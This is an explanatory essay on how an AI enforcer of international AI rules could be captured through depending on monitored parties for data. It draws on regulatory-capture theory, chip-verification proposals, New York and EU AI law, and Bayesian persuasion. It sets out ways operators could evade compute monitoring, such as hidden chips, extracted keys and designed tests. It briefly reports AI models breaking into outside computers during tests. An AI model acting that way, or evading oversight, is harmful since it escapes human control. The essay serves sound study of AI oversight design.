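# Dependence on monitored parties for information as a way an AI enforcer could be captured

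## Capture, information dependence and AI enforcers

Regulatory capture occurs when monitored parties cause a lasting shift in an enforcer's decisions, away from its mandate and toward their own interests. The enforcer is usually a public agency and the monitored parties are usually firms, though they can also be states overseen by international inspectorates. One of several scholarly explanations for capture starts from the fact that regulators learn much of what they know about a firm from the firm itself. Bank examiners read the bank's own books, and drug regulators read trials that the manufacturer ran. Information dependence is an enforcer's reliance on a monitored party for the data, access or expertise it needs to judge that party.

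Some writers on advanced AI have proposed that an AI system enforce a short list of rules on states and companies. Such a system would have no career to advance or election to win, so some familiar means of capture would not work on it. It would still have to find out what the monitored parties were doing, and it could be captured if it depended on them for that information.

### What counts as capture

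Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call regulation captured when an industry repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own, and does so by its own "intent and action". From this they derive three things that anyone alleging capture ought to show:

1. a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account of what good regulation would have looked like that is definite enough for someone to prove it wrong;
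2. a shift of policy away from that standard and toward the industry;
3. deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Accusations of capture most often fall short on the third item. An industry that profits from a rule may have been lucky, or the regulator may have made a mistake, and a motive proves little because every firm has one. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. They think the American case that comes closest to meeting the full standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into air transport, but even there they find the industry's causal role hard to prove.

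In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that past claims of capture have "often been greatly exaggerated". One of their examples is the Federal Radio Commission, which in 1927 refused to widen the broadcast spectrum. Later writers attributed the refusal to incumbent broadcasters who wanted to keep rivals out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

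The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom is more sceptical still in *Corralling Capture*. He finds little solid evidence that concentrated interests systematically win, and he points out that almost any policy can pass for public-spirited, which makes the baseline in the first item hard to establish. This is less of a problem for an enforcer with a few narrow rules, because the rules determine the correct decision, at least in clear cases. But Engstrom also suspects that scholars have looked for capture in the wrong place. American rulemaking is slow and fairly public, while decisions about whether to enforce, which an AI enforcer would routinely make, are small, numerous and hard to see from outside. His example is the Justice Department's choice of which whistleblower fraud suits to join. Until he built a large dataset of those suits, even the department's overseers in Congress had no overall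 view of its role.

The definition of capture requires intent only from the industry. The official need not be corrupt or even aware of what is happening, so an AI can be captured even if it has no desires that a firm could satisfy. A company whose broken sensor misleads an inspector has not captured the inspector, because it did not intend to mislead.

Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express as an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the minimum net benefit that makes the policy worth having. An uncaptured policy is worth having if *B − K ≥ η*. Capture is "strong" if *B − K − C < η*, so that the public would do better to scrap or replace the policy, and "weak" if the policy is still worth having. With invented figures of 10 for *B*, 4 for *K* and 1 for *η*, an enforcer could lose up to 5 to capture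 and remain worth keeping. Whoever judges a proposed AI enforcer therefore needs to estimate how much loss its dependence on monitored parties for information would cause, since showing that some dependence exists does little to settle whether the enforcer is worth having.

Early capture theorists worried mostly about incumbents using regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem today is "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. An AI enforcer could be captured in either way. It might overlook a breach, or it might halt a rival's project based on an incumbent's evidence.

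### Three routes

Most people picture capture as working through material rewards, such as campaign contributions or the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry later. Threats of legal or political retaliation also appeal to an official's self-interest. Both require an official with something to gain or lose.

Regulators can also be captured when they come to see the world so much as the industry does that they sincerely believe advancing its agenda serves the public. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture.

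Information dependence can affect an official whom neither money nor social ties have influenced. She wants to apply the rule and has her own view of the industry, but she can judge only on what the firm reports, measures, explains or lets her see. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the book, argues that regulators in technically complex fields need specialised information from business, and that their decisions may favour industry even while they pursue the public interest. The result may still be better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. So dependence, which is common, becomes capture only when a monitored party deliberately exploits it and the enforcer's decisions shift lastingly as a result.

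The economist John Kay holds that "the most common form of capture is honest", though he gives no count of cases to support "most common". He writes that every agency depends on the businesses it regulates for information. In his account, the people who run those businesses are often agreeable and sincerely believe that they do good, members of the public hardly ever call, and it takes unusual imagination to picture the industry organised any other way. The well-meaning regulator therefore comes to see things as the executives do. Kay does not separate this shared outlook from information dependence, and the two do tend to occur together in human officials. The distinction is useful for an AI enforcer because a designer might correct a skewed outlook by changing how the system is trained, but training cannot supply missing measurements.

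Kay's remedy is the kind of distance that judges keep from litigants, who may not take them to lunch. He acknowledges that this distance means losing "intimacy in knowledge and understanding". An AI could keep its distance more easily than any judge, but it would lose that intimacy too.

### How information entered the theory

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) is among the founding works on captured agencies. A core piece of its evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older such a commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter records what one interested observer expected and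 gives no direct evidence of what the commission did. The theory in the letter is that regulators come to share an industry's outlook as they grow familiar with it.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler attributed capture to a purchase rather than to familiarity. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", in return for votes and resources that the industry gives political parties. His argument relies on voters' lack of information, not on the agency's need for the firm's data. He estimated that the American oil import quota cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Because that loss was spread over the whole population, no single voter had much reason to study the policy, while refiners had a strong reason to. A retrospective in ProMarket (2021) likewise describes a contest between ignorant, unorganised consumers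 and well-informed producers.

Stigler's evidence was also thin. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where average railroad hauls were longer, and inferred that railroads fought trucks hardest on the short routes where the two competed. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay a rival explanation, that thinly populated states would have both longer hauls and less to fear from heavy trucks. They also note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is famous as the source of capture theory. Stigler advised rewarding commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the industry. An AI that earns nothing automatically meets that condition, but on his theory the industry would then offer its votes and money to whoever writes the AI's rules.

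In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole treat Congress as a principal that knows less than the regulated industry, with an agency in between. They conclude that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. They measure inefficiency by how much less Congress knows than the industry.

A firm can profit when Congress doesn't know its costs. In an example with invented numbers, a firm can make its product for 60, but Congress knows only that the cost is either 60 or 100. Congress allows a price of 100 to be sure of supply, and the firm keeps the extra 40 as long as nobody in authority learns the real cost. An agency able to discover that cost threatens the 40, so the firm has up to 40 to spend on the agency's silence. If Congress could see the cost itself, the firm would have nothing to protect. Consistent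 with this, Laffont and Tirole propose reducing what interest groups stand to gain, in part through "low-powered" incentive schemes, under which a firm keeps less of any saving it makes and so has less to hide. In the working-paper version, *The politics of government decision-making*, they expressly reject the supply-and-demand view in which the highest bidder captures the regulator.

This version of the theory applies most directly to AI enforcers. The 40 is still at stake when the official is an AI. If the firm cannot bribe the AI to stay silent, it gains just as much by keeping the AI uninformed, and it can spend the bribe money on shaping the report the AI relies on.

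### What a regulator can be short of

A regulator can lack information in several ways. Suppose a factory may be discharging a banned chemical into a river. The regulator may lack raw data because the factory owns the only meter on the outflow pipe. It may have the readings but lack the expertise to tell whether they are normal for that process. It may have a chemist and a sampling kit but no access to the site. Or it may have all of these but not enough time to work through ten thousand pages of records before the deadline.

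These shortages need different remedies, and a monitored party can exploit each in its own way. It can deliberately create the shortage of time by sending more material than anyone can process (information flooding). An agency may also pass on the firm's figures because gathering its own costs too much (soft capture). Luigi Zingales, also writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, asks whether industries capture academic economists. If they do, an agency that consults professors to escape the industry's influence may still be influenced, less visibly, by experts who look neutral.

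### What an AI enforcer would be

An AI enforcer here means an AI system with authority to detect breaches of a limited set of rules and to act on them or trigger action. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an AI alignment researcher, describes an ambitious version. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. In the post's scenario, the leading powers, perhaps the United States and China, agree to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than any human, with similar duties among nations. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the rise of competing ASIs, and would leave ordinary crime to national governments.

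The night watchman would have more duties than its name suggests, including stopping premature claims to outer space, guarding against entrenched AI-run authoritarianism and preventing "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. One commenter objected that terms like these are ambiguous and that few nations would accept them. The duties also require very different kinds of evidence. Satellites can detect an army massing at a border, but extortion in a private meeting may leave no evidence outside it.

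The post says little about how the system would know any of this. It calls for "minimally intrusive surveillance", detailed enough to keep the peace. The author thinks this would be easy for invasions and a little trickier for bioterrorism, but guesses that even the latter is "ultimately not that hard". The post doesn't specify who would own the sensors, and the system would have to rely on others for information about anything it doesn't watch itself. This dependence is clearest in its dealings with other AI projects. The night watchman would either block dangerous training runs or audit the resulting systems, possibly with extensive oversight of the training itself. In such an audit, the developer owns the computers and the logs, and employs the people who know what happened. The states that establish the night watchman are in a similar position, since it must watch them and they may also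 supply its initial forces and resources.

The comments under the post contain the best argument that an AI might depend less on the goodwill of those it inspects. A human inspector cannot forget what she saw in a secret facility, so a state has good reason to refuse her entry. One commenter suggests wiping an AI inspector's memory of everything except the official report, so that states could safely allow it to see more. Another replies that a promise to search only for weapons is "untrustworthy by default", and that the precedent would tempt people to use the searches for other things. A third doubts that even a perfectly aligned AI would be a better judge than an impartial human, and adds that powerful parties have rarely deferred to the impartial humans available. Even an AI with flawless judgment would still have to rely on the evidence available to it.

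*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes a related case for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Rival states could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, then equip those systems to enforce it. The systems' goals might include a ban on weapons of mass destruction. To keep the systems faithful, their operators could restore them to their original state for hard decisions, or take a majority vote among many copies. These safeguards protect the systems' values but do little to keep their information accurate, because copies that all read the same falsified log will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. The paper's discussion of surveillance assumes an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance, which could cheaply watch everyone as closely as it needed to. A less powerful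 enforcer has to rely on the parties it monitors for some of its information.

An AI enforcer differs from a human agency that uses AI tools because the system's own finding sets the consequence in motion. If software sorts tax returns and an official decides whom to pursue, the official can still be swayed by rewards or by coming to share the outlook of the parties she monitors, and the software mainly changes how much she can read. An agency whose officials approve whatever the software flags has something close to an AI enforcer, even if its rules describe the arrangement differently.

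No AI enforcer with this kind of authority over states and firms exists, so its behaviour has to be inferred from theory and from cases that resemble it only in some respects: human regulators, international inspectorates, automated monitoring, and the outside evaluators who now test AI companies' models.

An experiment could still help answer the question. A human official and an AI official would enforce the same rule on the same party, with the same true facts, while that party controlled some of the data, expertise, access or time. Researchers would measure how far each official's decisions moved toward the party's interest, compared with what the same official would decide using information the party could neither alter nor switch off. The results could show whether the shift persists, shrinks or grows for each of the four when the official is an AI.

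## Tracing each piece of information to its supplier

An assessment of a proposed AI enforcer can begin with a list of everything its decisions would depend on. For each item, the assessor asks who produces it, who could alter, delay or withhold it, and what would reveal that they had done so. Information is supplied if the enforcer has it only because a monitored party reported, measured or explained it, or granted a view of it. A source is independent if the monitored party can neither alter it nor switch it off. Many sources fall between the two, and some that look independent are useless without a figure from the monitored party to compare them with.

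### Six kinds of input

The main proposals for checking AI agreements start from declarations, which are the monitored party's reports about itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that organisations with thousands of high-end AI chips confidentially declare which chips they own and what they ran on them. The declarations would include training data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Verification would then mean checking that the declarations are accurate and complete.

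A verifier can check a false entry by rerunning part of the declared computation and comparing the results, but it cannot rerun computation that was never declared. Delay is easier to overlook than a false entry or an omission. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the state accepts.

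Relying on an instrument on the monitored party's premises still means trusting whoever built it, installed it and holds its cryptographic keys, so the list needs an entry for each. One proposal has AI chips log their own activity, which makes the chip manufacturer a supplier too. Chips could also report their own location, signing each report with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Unless engineers can make the chips tamper-proof, inspectors would have to make random visits to look for signs of tampering, so the instrument's reliability would depend on the inspectors' access. Even a reliable instrument provides no information about work that the operator has moved to other chips.

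The host controls when inspectors enter a site and can use a delay to rearrange what is inside. An inspector who gets in promptly can count chips, but she can't tell by looking whether a chip is running a forbidden training job or answering customers' questions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training. The list should therefore trace the inspector's finding back to the log.

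Enforcers use methods and thresholds to judge whether the facts show a violation, and monitored parties often write some of them. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice through which AI developers can show that they comply with its AI Act. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers who sign the code define their own risk tiers and decide whether a model has changed enough to need reassessment. They describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March its abilities may have shifted substantially, though no single adjustment was big enough to report. Everything the company told the regulator could still be true, but a test on a date the company did not choose could reveal the shift.

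An AI enforcer may also depend on the monitored party to explain anomalies. If a data centre's power use jumps for nine days and the operator blames a cooling fault, the operator's own engineers may be the only people who know whether that is true. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first. Focused investigations, temporary pauses of the chips or partial penalties could follow. This order is sensible, but it lets the monitored party give the first account of what happened. If that account is false, an outside contractor's repair invoice or separate interviews with the engineers could contradict it.

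The last input is the enforcer's own training data. Scher and Thiergart consider software that would classify what a chip is doing from outward signals such as power consumption. They expect that a well-resourced state could defeat it, but think it could be feasible if the operator temporarily let the classifier's developers see its code, because they could then train on correctly labelled examples. The operator would also choose which examples of lawful work the classifier learned from, which could affect its judgments long after the access ended. An assessor would want a record of where each example came from, and test cases produced on chips the operator does not control.

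### Working through an agreement on training runs

Suppose two states agree to limit the computation either may use to train a model, and they authorise an AI enforcer to order a halt to any training run that exceeds the limit. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so the enforcer could try to account for the chips' time. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, each data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier reruns some of the registered jobs in a facility both sides trust. The data centre then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a run over the limit.

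With invented figures, a data centre declares 10,000 chips, which over 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. The verifier confirms 18 million hours of lawful work, leaving 3.6 million. If a forbidden run would take 5 million, the data centre passes. But each of the following would overturn that result:

- The site really has 12,000 chips, so 7.92 million hours are unaccounted for.
- The operator's engineers have found a way to train with a third fewer chip-hours than the enforcer assumed, so a forbidden run now takes 3.33 million.
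- A second site passes with the same figures, and the two share one training run across their combined 7.2 million unverified hours.

The operator knows its chip count and its training efficiency better than anyone else does.

The table below applies the same questions to the mechanisms in the verification reports. Its last two columns are inferences from how each mechanism would work. Nobody has tried the mechanisms together under a real agreement, and Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

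| Input | Who produces it | How the host or operator could interfere | What could reveal interference | Survives if the host state stops cooperating? | Rests on a declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips and workloads | Chip owners and users | Omit chips, misdescribe jobs, file late | Chip sales records, reruns of sample jobs | No | It is one |
| Chip accounting | Operator's registry, plus a verifier | Register invented jobs | Reruns in a trusted facility | No | Yes |
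| Security features in chips | Chip maker and operator's chips | Extract keys, disable logging | Tamper evidence, random inspections | Reports stop, though locked chips might still refuse banned work | Yes, for the list of chips |
| Network taps and power sensors on site | Devices that both sides have vetted | Route work around them, run decoy jobs | Seals, comparison with rerun jobs | No | Yes, for the workload to compare |
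| Inspections and staff interviews | Inspectors and employees | Delay entry, coach staff | Short-notice visits, inconsistent answers | No | Often, for the list of sites |
| Electricity grid data | Utilities or foreign intelligence | Mask the load, build inside a power plant | Infrared images | Only if collected covertly | Yes, for turning power into computation |
| Satellite images | Other states and commercial firms | Build underground, hide the cooling | Power and customs data | Yes | Partly, for what a visible site is doing |
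| Customs and financial records | Governments, exporters and banks | Use shell companies, local chips or older chips | Comparison of exporters' and importers' records | Foreign records only | Yes, for the normal level of imports |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders | Keep teams small, block contact | Private interviews, while access lasts | Partly | No |
| National intelligence | Other states | Conceal or plant evidence | A second state's evidence | Yes | No |

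Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whether the suspected state must consent, which largely determines which methods would still work if that state stopped cooperating. Satellites, customs records and financial records are good for finding buildings, hardware and money, but much less useful for determining what a computer is calculating. If the state expelled the inspectors and disconnected the sensors, the enforcer could still learn that a large data centre existed and was giving off a lot of heat. But it would lose most of its evidence about whether the chips were training a forbidden model, unless an insider or a spy supplied some.

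The withdrawal is informative. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make the refusal a violation. Either approach gives an enforcer grounds to act, but the enforcer still doesn't learn what the host is doing.

Customs data are less independent than they look. Wasil and colleagues propose watching for a surge in chip imports far beyond the known needs of a region's declared facilities. If those facilities need 40,000 chips a year and the host declares a need for 60,000, it can import 20,000 spare chips without raising an alarm. The import records may still be accurate, because the false number is in the declaration. Power readings have a similar weakness, since estimating computation from electricity use requires knowing what equipment is running and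 how efficiently. Wasil and colleagues think coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations.

Adding more sources helps less when they depend on the same declaration. If three on-site devices each miss a violation 20% of the time and fail independently, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the operator left the chips used in the violation off its declaration, nobody fitted devices to them, and all three will miss it every time.

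Baker and colleagues allow for this by requiring a verifier to establish four separate things: that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that declared chips did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters of chips exist. A rational cheat picks whichever check is weakest, so the regime's overall detection probability, meaning its chance of finding a violation that is there, is roughly

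*P = min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)*.

If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the cheat builds a hidden cluster and has a 30% chance of being caught. Raising the first probability to 0.99 does not change that chance. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores small violations spread over several checks, but it shows a designer where more spending would help most. Better auditing of declared work will not make up for poor detection of hidden chips.

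National intelligence does best in the table because the host cannot switch it off and it needs no declaration. But in a treaty between rivals, the state that collects it is also a monitored party and has its own reasons to want the host found in breach. One disadvantage Baker and colleagues list is that third parties would have difficulty verifying this intelligence. An AI enforcer that relied on one rival's satellites and spies to check the other would depend less on the host but more on the accuser. The assessor should therefore identify which monitored parties each source is independent of.

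### When a regulator cannot yet ask

Hidden activity raises a legal problem as well as a technical one. Companies often use their most capable AI systems internally, for work such as writing code and running research, before releasing them or without ever releasing them. Users, journalists and competitors notice things about a released product whether or not the company wants them to. Kwon and Casper argue that an internal system gives outsiders no comparable signals.

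They describe a circular problem in regulating internal AI models. A regulator normally establishes jurisdiction over an activity, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. Jurisdiction over an AI model usually depends on facts such as how much computation went into training it, what it can do and whether anyone is using it. Only the company has those facts about an internal model, and the regulator cannot compel the company to disclose them before establishing jurisdiction.

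Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI. But officials can send a demand only to a company they know is covered, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the law with an internal system for years, and that officials would find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the system.

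New York has partly addressed this by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including unreleased ones. The registration rule (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue from developing, deploying or operating such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed, so a rival or an employee could notice if one is missing.

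The registration rule gives the state a list of companies to question but little guidance on what to ask. It requires names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not a list of models, their uses or the computing power behind them. The responsible office may require more information in the statement and may consider further reporting duties. The office will also receive the regular summaries on internal use. Under current state guidance, these are due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so an assessment from early January could arrive at the end of April. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries come without the underlying test data and that the law includes no mechanism for checking them.

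The penalty for not registering, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Over a full year the daily penalty adds up to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. Other penalties in the act, for failures such as misleading statements about catastrophic risk, reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to say how New York would pursue companies that fail to register.

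The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has a stronger power to request information. It first used this power in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the act lets the Commission require documents and any further information needed to show compliance, and that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model.

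How the Commission chose which companies to ask matters as much as its power to ask them. Mondaq reports that one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. The Commission could identify these companies without their help, because anyone can see that a public document is missing. The other set concerned safety and security, and followed a summer in which AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The Commission had relied on the companies for early notice of these incidents. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, one official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about them before they became public. The victim of a break-in may also report it, but when a model does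 research inside its own company, there may be nobody outside who is affected and would notice.

The Commission's powers over a model that a company never releases are less certain. Kwon and Casper think the powers would cover most such models, because the act treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a working system and puts that system into service, but they say important boundaries of the law remain untested. Detailed reports on a model's abilities are due only when a developer places it on the market. For purely internal systems, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents.

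Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies by October, and that the requests did not in themselves establish any breach. The threat of a fine for a false reply works only if the Commission can tell that the reply is false. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely solely on what developers tell it, and that it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission would then run the tests itself, but the developer would still supply the model. Scher and Thiergart list making sure that the evaluator has the right model as one of the main difficulties of such testing.

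## How a supplier can sway an impartial enforcer

The European Commission could learn more from a test it designed than from one a developer designed, even if the developer reported every result honestly. Kamenica (2019), a review of the economics of persuasion, names three ways to influence a decision: change the rewards for making it, make the desired choice easier to carry out, or control the information behind it. The first is hard to use on an enforcer with no career and no use for money. The third works even on an enforcer that wants only to be right and is Bayesian, meaning that it updates its probabilities perfectly as evidence arrives.

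### A test that violators can pass

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law makes him report whatever he finds. He picks an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, and three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants. She knows how he designed the investigation, but she could not do better by acquitting them.

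A firm can use the same method to avoid sanctions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of a firm's 100 sites violate a rule and the enforcer cannot tell which. It sanctions a site if the chance of a violation exceeds 50%, which is the right threshold when a wrongful sanction and a missed violation are equally bad. With no other evidence, it sanctions all 100. The firm now designs a test that passes every compliant site and two thirds of the violating ones:

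- 80 sites pass, of which 40 comply and 40 violate. The chance of a violation at each is exactly 50%, so the enforcer clears them.
- 20 sites fail, all of them violators, and the enforcer sanctions them.

The enforcer clears 80 sites although only 40 comply, so it makes 40 mistakes. Without the test, it would have made the same number by sanctioning the 40 compliant sites. With a fully revealing test, it would have made no mistakes and cleared only 40 sites, so the firm's design shifted 40 decisions in the firm's favour. If the enforcer might not clear sites that are exactly 50% likely to comply, the firm can pass 39 violators instead of 40, which makes clearing strictly the better decision.

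The only limit that the laws of probability put on the firm is that the enforcer's beliefs after the test, averaged over all the sites, must equal its belief beforehand. Here, 80 sites at 50% and 20 sites at 100% average to 60%. Within that limit, the firm concentrates suspicion on a few sites, which it would have lost anyway, and lowers suspicion of the rest just to the threshold.

The firm benefits from this test only because the enforcer would impose sanctions without it. If 40 of the 100 sites violated the rule, the enforcer would clear them all by default, and the firm would do best to provide no test. An assessor should therefore look for lenient tests where suspicion is high and missing tests where suspicion is low.

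More generally, if *p* is the initial chance of a violation and the enforcer sanctions above a threshold *t* that is lower than *p*, the firm can get a share *(1 − p)/(1 − t)* of its sites cleared. If the enforcer considers a missed violation four times as bad as a wrongful sanction, it sanctions any site with more than a 20% chance of a violation. The firm can then get only 50 sites cleared, 10 of them violators. Those 10 missed violations are as bad as the 40 wrongful sanctions the enforcer would impose without the test, so the enforcer still gains nothing from it.

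Every report in the example is true. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it exists, and prove that the sender could not gain more under any other rules of communication. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) states that if the prosecutor could say whatever he liked, the judge would ignore him and always acquit. An enforcer that hears only unverifiable claims would likewise ignore them and sanction all 100 sites. A law against false reporting can therefore give a firm that designs its own test more influence without making the enforcer more accurate. Developers who define their own risk tiers under the European code of practice have some of this freedom to design the test.

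To use it fully, a firm must know the enforcer's threshold. If the firm aims for 50% and the threshold is 45%, the enforcer clears nothing. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) describes perfect knowledge of the decision maker's preferences as a fundamental assumption of the model, and studies how a sender should act without it. An enforcer that published its threshold and applied it uniformly would give the firm that knowledge. Past decisions can also help. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the sender does not know how likely each state of the world is, but has a record of earlier decision makers' actions. The sender works out which starting beliefs could explain those actions, then picks the signal that does best in the worst of those cases.

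### Making the designed test less useful

A lenient test helps the firm because a small change in the enforcer's belief reverses the whole decision. If the enforcer instead fined each site $1 million multiplied by the chance of a violation, the average fine would be $600,000 under any test, because the average chance is always 60%. The firm would then gain nothing from a lenient test, but it would also have no reason to provide an informative one. An enforcer can scale fines this way, but usually not an order to halt a training run.

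Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who funds research to influence a politician who sets policy on a sliding scale. In their example, the lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, except in one borderline case where every study serves equally well. They note that this does not fit the observation that industry-funded studies often favour the industry. Their possible explanations include that the intended audience is not fully rational and that lobbyists can distort the results afterwards. The model shows that perfect reasoning is not enough to protect an enforcer, but it does not explain every biased study.

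An enforcer might also commit in advance to a rule for sanctions. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe in a footnote that full disclosure is an equilibrium if the decision maker can commit to the sender's least preferred action whenever any doubt remains. A human official would find this promise hard to keep, because she would think it wrong to sanction a site once a test had reduced the chance of a violation to 30%. Firms might find the promise easier to believe if it were a fixed rule in software. But real tests always leave some doubt, so an enforcer that demanded certainty would sanction everyone. It would do better to name the most informative test available and sanction any site that used a different one.

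Even a poor independent source can help. Suppose the enforcer has a sensor that the firm cannot tamper with and that reads each site correctly 60% of the time. Alone, the sensor is useless, because a "compliant" reading lowers the chance of a violation only from 60% to 50%, and the enforcer would make 40 mistakes with or without it. But with the sensor, the enforcer would no longer clear every site that passes the firm's original test. A "violation" reading would raise a passing site's chance of a violation from 50% to 60%, and the enforcer would sanction it. The firm's best response is a stricter test that passes about 27 violators instead of 40. A passing site then has a 40% chance of a violation, and a "violation" reading raises that only to 50%, so the enforcer still clears it. Mistakes fall from 40 to about 27, even though the readings never change a decision.

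A more accurate sensor does not always mean fewer mistakes. By the same calculation, a sensor that is right 70% of the time leaves 17 mistakes, but one that is right 80% of the time leaves 20. With the better sensor, the firm gains more from a vaguer test, under which sites with a bad result can still escape if the sensor happens to read "compliant". An assessor therefore needs to consider both a new instrument's accuracy and how the firm would redesign its own evidence in response.

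### When silence counts as an admission

Two papers from 1981 suggest that an interested party may have to reveal everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that he has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because each seller who reveals good news lowers the average quality among those who stay silent.

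Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls games of persuasion, such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. The decision maker in his model adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anyone who withholds information does so because it is very unfavourable. If the firm with 100 sites already held a conclusive reading for each, it would show the 40 compliant readings, and the enforcer would sanction the other 60 sites without error.

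Despite this result, a firm can still sway the enforcer with a lenient test. Grossman's seller already knows how many apples are in the box, whereas a firm can choose what to find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private and may then withhold some or all of it, as long as whatever it reveals is verifiable. They prove that the possible outcomes are the same as when the sender must report everything. A sceptical enforcer can make the firm reveal whether a site passed, but can't obtain a measurement that the firm never made.

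Unravelling also requires the enforcer to know that the firm has something to reveal. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In one of the two theories Dye (1985) offers in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* for why managers might withhold information, investors can't be sure that the manager has any. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) explains that investors who hear nothing then can't tell whether the managers know nothing or have bad news. In equilibrium, managers disclose only part of what they know. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about witnesses, whose listeners may be unsure both of the facts and of how much the witness knows.

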